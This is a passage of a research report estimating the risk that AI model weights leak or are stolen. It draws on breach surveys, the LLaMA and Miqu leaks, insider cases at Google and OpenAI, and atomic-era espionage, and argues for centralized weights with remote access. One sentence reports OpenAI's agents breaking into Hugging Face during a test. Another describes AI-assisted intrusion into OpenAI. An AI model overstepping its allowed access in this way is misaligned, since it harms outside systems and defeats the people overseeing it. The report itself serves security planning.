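Defining a breach differently can reverse the ranking of insiders and outsiders. In DSIT's British survey, 6% of large businesses said staff had opened files or networks without permission, and 3% said outsiders had. DSIT asked about unauthorized access, including accidental access, whereas Verizon counts only cases with evidence that data got out. Staff probably break access rules often, but the cases that reach a breach investigator are mostly attacks from outside.

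Counts of victims by company size also can't show risk without the total number of firms of each size. Among ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew, about 96% had fewer than 1,000 employees, but DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* notes that small organizations make up the overwhelming majority of businesses. If 99.9% of firms had fewer than 1,000 employees, the other 0.1% would account for 4% of the victims, and a large firm would be about 40 times as likely to be a victim as a small one. The records of caught spies lacked the same kind of total.

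The attackers also differ. Verizon describes many ransomware attacks as opportunistic. The gangs try many organizations and break into those whose passwords have been stolen or whose equipment is unpatched. Someone who wants a particular model would have to keep trying the few organizations that hold it. State-affiliated attackers, who took part in close to 15% of breaches, are probably a better comparison for such a thief.

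### Errors that follow the copies

Most errors that expose ordinary data wouldn't expose model weights. In 61% of Verizon's error cases, someone delivered information to the wrong recipient, such as by putting a letter in the wrong envelope or sending an email to the wrong address. Weights are unlikely to leak this way because a terabyte of data is too large to attach to an email. Another 11% involved lost documents and devices, which would expose weights only if someone had copied them to a portable drive. Misconfiguration, where someone connects a store of data to the internet without proper access controls, accounted for 13% and could expose weights in almost the same way as other data.

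That is only about 1% of all recorded breaches, but the record depends heavily on who finds the mistake. Security researchers discover most of these exposures and try to tell the owner. Verizon points out that nobody knows how often someone less honest had already copied the data. Model weights could leak in the same way, and the owner might fix the error believing that nobody had copied them.

The large size of model weights offers little protection against a leak. Nevo and colleagues describe how Microsoft AI researchers accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public in 2023, including backups of employees' workstations, passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. An access token for the company's cloud storage gave permission to far more data than its creator intended. Thirty-eight terabytes could hold 38 copies of a one-terabyte model, and cloud storage is designed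 for downloading large files quickly. An output limit on the system that normally holds the weights would not slow the download of a forgotten copy stored elsewhere.

The risk of this leak depended on how many tokens and storage accounts there were and whether anyone checked them. The number of Microsoft employees with permission to read the files made no difference, since the token let in anyone who had it. Nevo and colleagues list similar cases. An attacker got into Uber's user data through backups on a system less secure than the main one. A hacker broke into nearly 23,000 databases running MongoDB software that were online without a password, and demanded ransoms. Several companies threw away hard drives without destroying the data on them.

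The chance of a leak through such an error depends on how many copies exist and how long each error lasts. Suppose that each copy of the weights has a 2% chance per year of being exposed to the internet by mistake, and that strangers find an exposed copy once every six months on average. If the mistake lasts eight months, roughly as long as half of the suppliers' permission problems, the chance that a stranger finds the copy is 1 − e^(−8/6), or 74%. If weekly checks lead to a fix within seven days, the chance is about 4%.

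| Copies of the weights | Yearly risk if errors last eight months | Yearly risk if errors last one week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 30 | 36% | 2.2% |

Ten times as many copies bring roughly eight to ten times the risk, and faster repairs cut the risk by a factor of about sixteen to twenty. Neither effect depends on how many people have access. The rates behind these estimates are invented, and the least certain is the six months assumed for strangers to find a mistake. The MongoDB case suggests that this may be too long, because one person could look for the same mistake at thousands of organizations.

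The number of holders also affects the risk if they keep their own copies, like the forgotten duplicates that Nevo and colleagues list. Suppose that a program has three official copies and that one holder in ten keeps another. With 50 holders there are eight copies, and with 500 there are 53. If errors last eight months, the yearly risk rises from 11% to 54%. If the program forbids private copies and enforces the rule, the risk is 4.4% with either 50 or 500 holders.

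A program with several performers can't avoid extra copies so easily, because each performer that runs the model on its own servers needs at least one copy and usually a backup. Ten performers with three copies each match the last row of the table even if no researcher makes another copy.

Nevo and colleagues urgently recommend that developers centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, as a separate measure from reducing the number of people with access. Centralizing copies may be the easier of the two for many programs. In the table, deleting 20 of the 30 copies lowers the yearly risk from 36% to 14%, and researchers can all keep working as before if the deleted copies are old backups and leftovers from training.

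## Known leaks and break-ins at AI developers

Breach surveys cover many industries, so their averages are a rough guide to AI developers. There are far fewer public reports of incidents at AI developers, but they are more directly relevant, and some involve model weights. In the two best-known unauthorized releases of weights, the developer had already given copies to people outside the company. Employees and intruders have obtained documents, code and messages from AI developers, but no developer has publicly reported that an employee or intruder took its weights.

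### LLaMA, February and March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, as a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and company laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta sent the files to those it approved. On March 3, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share it with others.

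Meta hadn't said how many people it had approved by then, and nobody has publicly established who posted the link. The most likely source is an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one, because many researchers had just received copies. A Meta employee could also have posted it.

The LLaMA files were small by today's standards. At two bytes per weight, the largest model takes up 130 gigabytes and all four take up about 240. A one-gigabit connection can copy all of them in about half an hour. Limiting how much data could leave Meta's servers wouldn't have prevented the leak, since each approved researcher already had a full copy on a machine that Meta didn't control.

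Meta asked websites to take copies down, but this did little to stop the files from spreading. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had weighed the risks before sharing the model. Meta defended its approach, and in July it offered the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

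### Miqu, January 2024

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Other users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of a closed model from the French company Mistral. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked the model. He said it was an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and that the company had distributed it fairly openly.

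The leaked files stored each weight less precisely than the original. The largest was about 50 gigabytes, while 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model still worked well enough for people to recognize who had made it. This supports RAND's advice to assume that a thief needs much less than the full file.

Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a model's origin. He didn't say whether Mistral learned from it which customer had lost the file. A developer that marks each customer's copy differently can trace a leak to its source, which removes one obstacle to holding performers liable. A watermark can't undo a leak, though. Mensch didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the file, but suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

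### How much two leaks can show

Outside holders appear to have caused both leaks, but two cases are too few to show that they cause most leaks. The 95% confidence interval for their share of such leaks extends down to 16%. The attribution of the LLaMA leak to an outsider is an inference.

The known cases do not show that an outside holder is riskier than an employee. Suppose that 1,000 approved researchers and 100 Meta employees could copy LLaMA, and that all of them were equally likely to leak it. If one of them did, there would be a 91% chance that it was a researcher, because there were more of them. A fair comparison would also include outside holders who never leaked anything. For example, OpenAI has shared unreleased weights with Microsoft, and no leak from Microsoft is publicly known.

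The speed of the leaks is more informative. It can be converted to a leak rate using Grimes's assumption that a secret had an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. If Meta approved 1,000 people at once, they had held the weights for a total of about 19 person-years by March 3, which implies a rate of 3.6% per person per year. With 10,000 people, the rate would be 0.36%. Customers had Miqu for at most four months, since Mensch said that its main training finished in late September 2023. If 100 of their staff could read the file, the implied rate is about 2%, the same as Nevo's illustrative figure.

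Even the lowest of these rates is more than three times as high as 1 in 1,000, the top of the range that seemed plausible from espionage records. Part of the gap arises because this calculation, like Grimes's, is biased toward exposed cases. But the holders also differed from people with security clearances. Meta gave LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, many of whom probably thought everyone should have it, and Mistral said it hadn't guarded its model closely. Someone who leaks a model under those conditions may not feel that they are betraying anyone.

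A program that screens its holders and tells them the weights are secret should expect a much lower leak rate, but not from outside holders who have only agreed to terms of use.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented case of insider theft at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. They described Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer to train models. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

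In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but the trade secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In October, while Ding was appealing, the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

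*When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) notes that Ding used routine logins and approved tools, and that such conduct can continue for months without setting off an alarm. An output limit designed for weights wouldn't have stopped him. If a page takes up 100 kilobytes, 2,000 pages come to 200 megabytes, a fifth of the one-gigabyte monthly quota in RAND's example. Google eventually detected unusual activity and referred it to the authorities, but by then Ding had had the files for months.

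Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors alleged an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look as though Ding was in the office while he was in China promoting his own company. A security team that checked logins against door records would have seen nothing odd.

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defense. If the claim is true, it is a worrying sign about Google's security, because many other people could have taken the same files.

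Google is also among the companies named in a separate case against three Silicon Valley engineers. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* accuses them of conspiring to steal trade secrets and of moving confidential data to unauthorized locations, including Iran. If prosecutors prove these charges, the case will be an example of insiders working together, which a two-person rule assumes is rare.

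### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026, the US Department of Justice announced in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, faced a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He had joined the company in 2025 after working at Meta, according to a LinkedIn profile cited in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

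Prosecutors allege that Alfozan hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around September 28. OpenAI found it two days later, examined it, and reported the employee it thought responsible to the FBI. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, prosecutors told a court in November that they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, and that dozens of them captured meetings at OpenAI. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His trial should start on January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

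The government has not charged Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, with espionage. Shortly before the November hearing, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, as The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports. But at the hearing they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1 million bond. OpenAI has said it saw no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, according to Fortune's reporting in UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

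Whatever the trial decides, someone hid a recorder in that room. Anyone who can enter the room, including a cleaner or a visitor, could plant one without having permission to open any files, so the relevant number is how many people can get into the building. This matters less for weights than for know-how, but a recorder could also pick up people discussing which staff have access and how the company protects its servers, and a thief could use both.

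A court filing also alleges that Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI's staff to look for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Companies often rely on employees not knowing where a sensitive document is. An AI search tool removes that protection, even if the same number of people have permission to open the document.

### Break-ins from outside

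In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the intruder reached only company-wide channels in Slack, its internal messaging system. The New York Times first reported the break-in in July 2024.

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public discussion forum to its main internal code store in less than 72 hours (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). Another company, Discourse, hosted the forum. With help from Anthropic's Claude models, the researchers used a flaw there to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, some of which were connected to the code. They suggested one harmless change to a documentation file to prove they had got in, and then stopped.

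OpenAI thanked the researchers, revoked the affected logins and narrowed the permissions that had let them in. Its review found "limited reads" of code changes and of information about its private code repositories, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. Nobody at OpenAI accepted the suggested change. The researchers could read a great deal without anyone's approval but apparently could not alter the code alone, so a review rule like those that protect weights seems to have worked. Because they stopped voluntarily, the small amount they read doesn't show how much a thief would have taken.

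The third break-in is harder to assess. In late October 2026, a startup called Cathedral Systems claimed that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of the company's models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contact details for customers and partners and basic user account records. In its statement as reported, Anthropic neither confirmed nor ruled out the Slack claim. Cathedral's chief executive did not respond to Reuters.

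In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, in what the company called "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). The incident is another reason to count AI agents among those with access to model weights.

### How many people could read OpenAI's code

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had worried for years about how widely information circulated inside the company. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, known as a monorepo, and anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The five people said that some staff who raised concerns got the impression that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote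 on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain the weights or critical details of its models. It also says it now reviews the security of its internal tools regularly, which three of the people said it hadn't done before. One of the sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

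The two versions are mostly compatible. OpenAI didn't deny that many employees could read the monorepo, and Hacktron's researchers reached it through employee accounts, which is independent evidence that an ordinary account could be enough to get in. The two versions differ mainly on how valuable the code is. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Mint that the monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets, while OpenAI says critical details are elsewhere. An outsider can't settle this, but both sides agree that the weights aren't in the monorepo.

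Wide access greatly increases the risk from this kind of attack. Suppose a flaw exposes the logins of 3% of a company's staff, chosen at random. If 200 people can read the code, the chance that at least one of them is exposed is 99.8%. If only ten can read the weights, the chance is 26%, and the thief still has to get the weights out. Neither figure depends on the total number of staff.

### The cases side by side

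| Case | Who had or gained access | Route | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably an approved outside researcher | Posted a copy online | Full weights |
| Miqu, 2024 | A customer's employee, according to Mistral | Posted a copy online | Compressed weights |
| Ding, 2022–2023 (convicted of trade secret theft, appealing) | Google employee | Uploaded files to a personal account | Documents on chips and data centers |
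| Three engineers (charged, not convicted) | Silicon Valley engineers | Allegedly moved files to unauthorized locations | Alleged trade secrets |
| Alfozan, 2026 (charged, pleaded not guilty) | OpenAI employee | Allegedly hid a recorder | Recordings of meetings, according to prosecutors |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Outsider | Internal messages | Details about GPT-4 |
| Hacktron, 2026 | Security researchers | Employee accounts, through a forum run by a supplier | Limited reads of code changes and related information |
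| Cathedral, 2026 | Security startup | Not public | Contact details and account records, according to Anthropic |

In both cases where weights leaked, the probable leaker already had a full copy on a machine the developer didn't control. The other cases involve code, documents or conversations, which a company usually shares with far more of its staff than it shares weights. The 2023 intruder saw channels that everyone at OpenAI could read, and Ding's lawyers said his files were also widely accessible within the company. We would expect this pattern if wider access makes a leak more likely.

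The pattern has other explanations. Weights are much larger than documents, and developers probably guard them better. Some thieves may also prefer know-how. Ding, for example, wanted to build a supercomputer, and a copy of Google's model would have been little help with that. The table therefore can't separate the effect of a shorter access list from the effect of better security.

### Who reveals an incident

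Each case in the table is public because someone wanted to reveal it or because the victim caught the culprit. The people who released LLaMA and Miqu posted them openly. Hacktron and Cathedral are security companies that gain attention from announcing a successful break-in. Google and OpenAI reported their employees to the authorities. A state that stole a model to use it secretly would not announce the theft, so the table could be missing such cases.

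Counting only public leaks may understate how often employees take weights compared with outside holders. Suppose outsiders with a copy leaked weights five times and employees stole them five times. If two in five of the outsiders posted the file publicly, but only one in twenty of the employees did, the public would hear of two leaks by outsiders and probably none by employees. That matches the record so far, so the record is consistent with both groups causing the same number of losses. Employees have reason to keep a theft secret, because a public leak could lead to dismissal and prosecution, and a buyer may pay more for a model that nobody else has.

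There is also a bias the other way, because a developer can examine its own logs when it suspects an employee but usually has no logs from a customer's servers. If a customer's employee quietly sold a copy, the developer might never learn of it. The hidden cases could therefore be mostly at developers or mostly at customers.

Developers may also miss what happens on their own systems. Reuters reported that in an incident involving the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI's staff realized that the company's AI was responsible only after an outside group found the activity. Incidents that a company knows about can also stay private, as the 2023 break-in did for more than a year.

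The lack of a known theft of closely held weights is therefore only weak evidence that such thefts are rare. Suppose that five developers have each guarded such weights for four years, or 20 developer-years, and that none has disclosed a theft. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with up to 0.15 disclosed thefts per developer per year. If developers notice and disclose only one theft in five, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 a year, which would give each developer a more than 50% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The actual rate may be close to zero, but the public record of AI developers is too short to show whether it is.

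## Espionage in large weapons programs relative to their size

The record of AI developers covers only a few years, and some thefts go undiscovered for decades. Older weapons programs have longer records, and governments have since opened archives and historians have matched spies' codenames to real people. The most closely studied program is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs. Its laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, had about one known spy for every 3,000 person-years, more than 600 times the rate for Americans with security clearances.

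### Counting the Manhattan Project twice

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to estimate that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945. Many stayed only a few months, and he found that a monthly turnover of about 17% fits the hiring totals. If 125,000 of the hires filled new posts and the other 360,000 replaced people who left, that turnover rate implies roughly 180,000 person-years of work.

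Five people who worked on the American project are known by name to have spied for the Soviet Union. Four were at Los Alamos: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer. The fifth, George Koval, was a Soviet military intelligence agent who worked at the Oak Ridge uranium plant in Tennessee. Five spies in 180,000 person-years is 28 per million person-years, over 50 times the rate of 0.5 per million for cleared people.

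The true number is higher. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history on the website of the US Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI), lists sources whom nobody has positively identified. They include a physicist codenamed MAR, who moved to the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, in 1943, and a stranger who left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York in the summer of 1944. Investigators also removed several people from laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. If the total was ten, the rate was 56 per million.

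Official wartime figures are of limited use. According to FBI Studies (2014), investigators cataloged 1,500 leaks, 200 acts of sabotage and 100 cases of espionage between 1943 and 1945. If all 100 espionage cases were real, the rate would be about 560 per million person-years, but the total probably includes suspicions that were never confirmed. The investigators said their work had prevented any substantial leak of information, but Fuchs had by then described the bomb to Moscow in detail.

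The best available figures for Los Alamos are for residents. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* (1973) gives a population of about 1,500 in January 1943, 5,675 at the end of 1944 and an estimated 8,200 in 1945. That comes to about 12,000 person-years by August 1945. This total includes construction workers, cooks, spouses and children, so the espionage rate among people who worked on the bomb must have been higher.

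| Group | Person-years to August 1945 | Known spies | Spies per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 180,000 | 5 | 28 |
| Everywhere except Los Alamos | 168,000 | 1 | 6 |
| Los Alamos, all residents | 12,000 | 4 | 330 |
| Los Alamos technical staff, if they were a third of residents | 4,000 | 4 | 1,000 |

The last row matches the highest rate that the espionage records did not rule out for an AI program, 1 in 1,000 a year. Because the Los Alamos figures are based on only four spies, chance could easily have made them two or three times too high or too low.

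As with security clearances, the average for the whole project is misleading because most of its workers knew little worth passing on. A laborer who poured concrete at Hanford for five months might not have known what the plant was for. Soviet intelligence pressed its officers in America to find sources who did know, and people who volunteered had to have useful information to offer. Recruitment and volunteering therefore both concentrate spies among the people who know the most.

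Historians have also searched hardest for spies at Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, warns that the focus on its spies draws attention away from places such as Oak Ridge. But even if ten more spies went undiscovered elsewhere, the rate outside Los Alamos would be only about 65 per million, a fifth of the Los Alamos rate.

### How the count kept rising

Los Alamos had strict security. Guards checked passes at two fences, censors read everyone's mail from December 1943, security staff listened to some long-distance calls, and armed escorts accompanied key scientists when they traveled. The security office grew from two people in 1943 to 35 in March 1945. Yet, as Wellerstein points out, it didn't catch a single spy there. The publicly known total rose only later:

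| Year | Spies at Los Alamos known to the public | Implied rate per million person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 0 | 0 |
| 1950 | 2 (Fuchs, Greenglass) | 170 |
| 1995 | 3 (Hall) | 250 |
| 2019 | 4 (Seborer) | 330 |

Much of the evidence came from Venona, an American project that decrypted Soviet intelligence cables from the 1940s. It led investigators to Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950. His confession led them to his courier, Harry Gold, and then to Greenglass. Venona also exposed Hall, but he admitted nothing under questioning and the government was unwilling to reveal its codebreaking in court, so he stayed free. The public learned about him when the government released the decrypted cables in 1995.

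The cables don't mention Seborer. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) identified him from FBI files. The FBI had first heard of his spying in the mid-1950s from an informant high in the American Communist Party, and it limited its inquiries to protect that informant. Notes from Soviet archives independently describe a source at Los Alamos codenamed GODSEND who, like Seborer, had two brothers in the same spy ring.

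The count could also have been too high. Memoirs by Soviet intelligence officers led some writers to believe that Los Alamos had another spy, called Perseus. Klehr and Haynes conclude that he never existed, and that Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive.

The authorities knew about Hall's and Seborer's thefts for decades and had good reasons to keep quiet. A government that learned of stolen model weights by reading a rival's messages might also keep the theft secret, perhaps even from the developer.

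### What each spy could reach

According to *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020), technicians at Los Alamos received only the information their tasks required, while the scientific staff had much broader access. The scientists also met weekly to discuss the work. The laboratory needed them to solve problems that crossed its divisions, so it accepted the risk of giving them broader access.

Fuchs had the widest view. As a senior theorist, he attended meetings across divisions and knew something about every major part of the laboratory's work. He thoroughly understood implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. Before Los Alamos, he had worked on the design of the plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, knew less, but his information on implosion let Moscow check what Fuchs had sent.

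Greenglass knew the shapes of the explosive charges and how the laboratory cast them. Seborer worked on the circuit that fired the detonators and on instruments for measuring test explosions, though nobody knows exactly what he passed on. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, thinks Seborer's information was comparable to Greenglass's. He rejects the New York Times's 2020 suggestion that Seborer's knowledge probably surpassed that of the other three, because Seborer would have known nothing about producing uranium or plutonium and little about weapons physics.

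Compartments therefore seem to have limited the loss from two of the four spies but done little about the most damaging one. They also didn't fully restrict technicians, since laboratory rules let staff leave safes open as long as somebody with permission to see the contents was watching.

Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass worked at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another's spying, according to OSTI. A two-person rule would have hindered spies like these unless Soviet intelligence, which knew about all three, had introduced them to one another. But they weren't independent in the way the simplest formula assumes. Most of the project's spies were volunteers who sympathized with communism, so the same political movement made each of them more likely to spy. Greenglass and Seborer also had relatives in espionage.

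### Britain's atomic project and Bletchley Park

Soviet spies also infiltrated Britain's atomic research, which began before the Manhattan Project and had a tiny fraction of its staff. Fuchs joined the British work in 1941. Alan Nunn May, a physicist on the joint British and Canadian project, visited the Chicago laboratory several times in 1944 and in February 1945 gave Soviet intelligence what he had learned. A defector from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa exposed him later that year, and a British court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

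Melita Norwood, a secretary at a metals research association that worked for the British atomic project, passed the association's documents to Moscow. The public learned of it only in 1999. John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister who saw some of the project's discussions, was probably the first to tell Moscow about the project, in 1941, although he later denied this. A list of atomic scientists would have left out both of them, just as a list of AI researchers leaves out administrators.

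If the British project employed 1,000 people for five years, Nunn May and Norwood alone give it a rate of 400 spies per million person-years. With 3,000 people, the rate would be 130. Either way, this much smaller program had a rate closer to Los Alamos's than to the whole Manhattan Project's.

Bletchley Park, the British center that broke German military codes, had about 9,000 staff by early 1945. Germany never discovered that Britain was reading its messages, and the public heard little about the work until the 1970s. But John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted German messages to Moscow. If the staff averaged 4,000 over five years, that is one known spy per 20,000 person-years, or 50 per million person-years.

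So the same staff kept a secret from one country but not from another, as also happened in the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies got inside the project repeatedly, while German and Japanese spies never did. Its size was the same in each case, but the Soviet Union had thousands of sympathizers in America and Britain, and Germany's spy network in America had mostly been caught. For an AI developer, the number of people and organizations that hold the weights may matter less than whether any of them sympathize with someone who wants the weights.

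Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet bomb project employed about 600,000 people, as many as the American one. Yet no Western agent inside it during the 1940s is publicly known, and its first test in August 1949 came well before the CIA expected it.

### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch subcontractor

In the 1970s, a theft from a European uranium program began at one of its subcontractors. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up a company called Urenco to enrich uranium with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate its lighter atoms from the heavier ones. In May 1972 FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm used by the Dutch partner, hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had just finished his doctorate in Belgium.

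Khan had only a limited clearance, but he was soon visiting the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo. In late 1974 he spent 16 days there helping to translate German documents on the most advanced centrifuge into Dutch. Colleagues saw him taking notes in a foreign script, and when one asked, he said he was writing home. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and by the time he did this work, Khan had offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto.

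Frits Veerman, a photographer who shared an office with Khan, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors, who didn't act. Veerman later lost his job. In 1975 the Dutch authorities became suspicious, and FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work. He went to Pakistan that December and didn't come back. He had the designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him.

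A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities hadn't served the summons properly. By then his laboratory at Kahuta was enriching uranium with machines based on the stolen designs. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and he confessed to this on television in 2004.

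Khan's case is strong evidence that one careless organization can undo the security of careful ones. The most advanced design was German, and the German partner would have lost it no matter how well it guarded its own offices. Staff at Almelo let Khan, who worked for the subcontractor FDO, read documents beyond his clearance, and FDO ignored a colleague's warning about him. Expelling FDO would have kept Khan out, but so would enforcing his clearance at the plant.

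### The W-88 investigation

In 1995 a Chinese man gave the CIA a Chinese document, dated 1988, that described features of the W-88, a compact warhead that Los Alamos designed for submarine missiles. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him, and nobody has satisfactorily explained why China would reveal what it knew.

In 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, reported that China had stolen design information on the W-88 and other warheads. American intelligence agencies reviewed the matter that year and agreed that espionage had probably helped China, but couldn't determine how much of its progress came from spying and how much from public sources and its own research.

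Investigators had focused on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret data, but never with giving the W-88 design to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000. The judge apologized to him. A Justice Department review found that investigators had settled on Los Alamos and Lee too early.

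Los Alamos was only one of many possible sources. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence there, said that a description of the warhead had gone to hundreds of addresses in the government, the armed forces and contractors. When so many offices hold the same information, it may be impossible to trace a leak and decide whether to count it against the laboratory, the Navy or a contractor.

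Lee's case is also relevant to model weights because, whatever his motive, he was an authorized user who copied secret data over several years, and the laboratory didn't notice until 1999. In the 1990s he copied a large library of weapons-design software from a secret network to an open one and then onto portable tapes. He said that the tapes were backups and that he had thrown the missing ones away.

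### Does size predict penetration?

All of the Western programs here lost secrets to spies, so comparing whether they had spies can't reveal an effect of size. At the rate for Los Alamos residents, a program with 12,000 person-years has a 98% chance of at least one spy, and doubling its size could hardly raise that. Small programs would be more informative, but historians seldom write about secret teams of 50 people that lost no secrets.

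The number of spies allows a slightly better test. Suppose everyone in the Manhattan Project, Bletchley Park and the British atomic project had the same chance of becoming a spy. If Fuchs is counted only with the Americans, the three programs had eight known spies in about 205,000 person-years, or 39 per million person-years. At that rate, the British atomic project, with an assumed 5,000 person-years, would have had 0.2 spies, but it had two.

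Los Alamos is a fairer comparison than the whole Manhattan Project because counting only its staff excludes most of the people who knew nothing useful. It had seven spies in 37,000 person-years, or 190 per million person-years.

| Program | Known spies | Expected if spies rise in proportion to person-years | Expected if size makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Bletchley Park | 1 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
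| British atomic project | 2 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

Three programs with seven spies are too few to show whether risk grows in proportion to staff or doesn't depend on staff at all, so neither column can be ruled out. The pattern is also based on one adversary, the Soviet Union, in one decade, and better evidence from Russian archives could change every number in the second column.

The rates are more useful for judging how likely a theft is in a program of a given size. If holders of valuable weights spied as often as Los Alamos residents did, a program with 50 holders would have a 1.7% chance of a new spy each year, and one with 500 would have a 15% chance. These estimates are probably too high for a time without a movement as widespread as wartime communism, but too low if most of the residents should not have been counted.

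### Why weights are easier to steal than a bomb

Nobody could steal the whole atomic bomb project. Fuchs passed information over several years and risked being caught at each meeting with a courier. The Soviet Union then had to produce its own plutonium, which was most of the work. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to measure, because Soviet scientists didn't entirely trust the information and repeated the work themselves. Producing enriched uranium from Khan's designs also took years of purchasing and engineering.

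A thief who copies model weights gets the finished product. He can run the copy to check that it is genuine, so he doesn't need a second spy to confirm what the first one sent.

Compartmentalization limited Greenglass to one part of the bomb, but anyone who can read a model's weights file can copy all of it. A developer can still use a short access list to keep technicians like Greenglass and Seborer away from the file. That list would probably include someone like Fuchs, though, because his job was to understand how the whole design worked.

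## Central weights with remote access for outside researchers

Fuchs needed to see the whole bomb project to do his job, so no access list could have kept its secrets from him. A program that holds model weights can instead keep them at one site, or a few, and let researchers elsewhere send in questions or code and get results back. These researchers can study the whole model without holding the file. When another university joins, the program gains users but no new copy, backup or team of server administrators.

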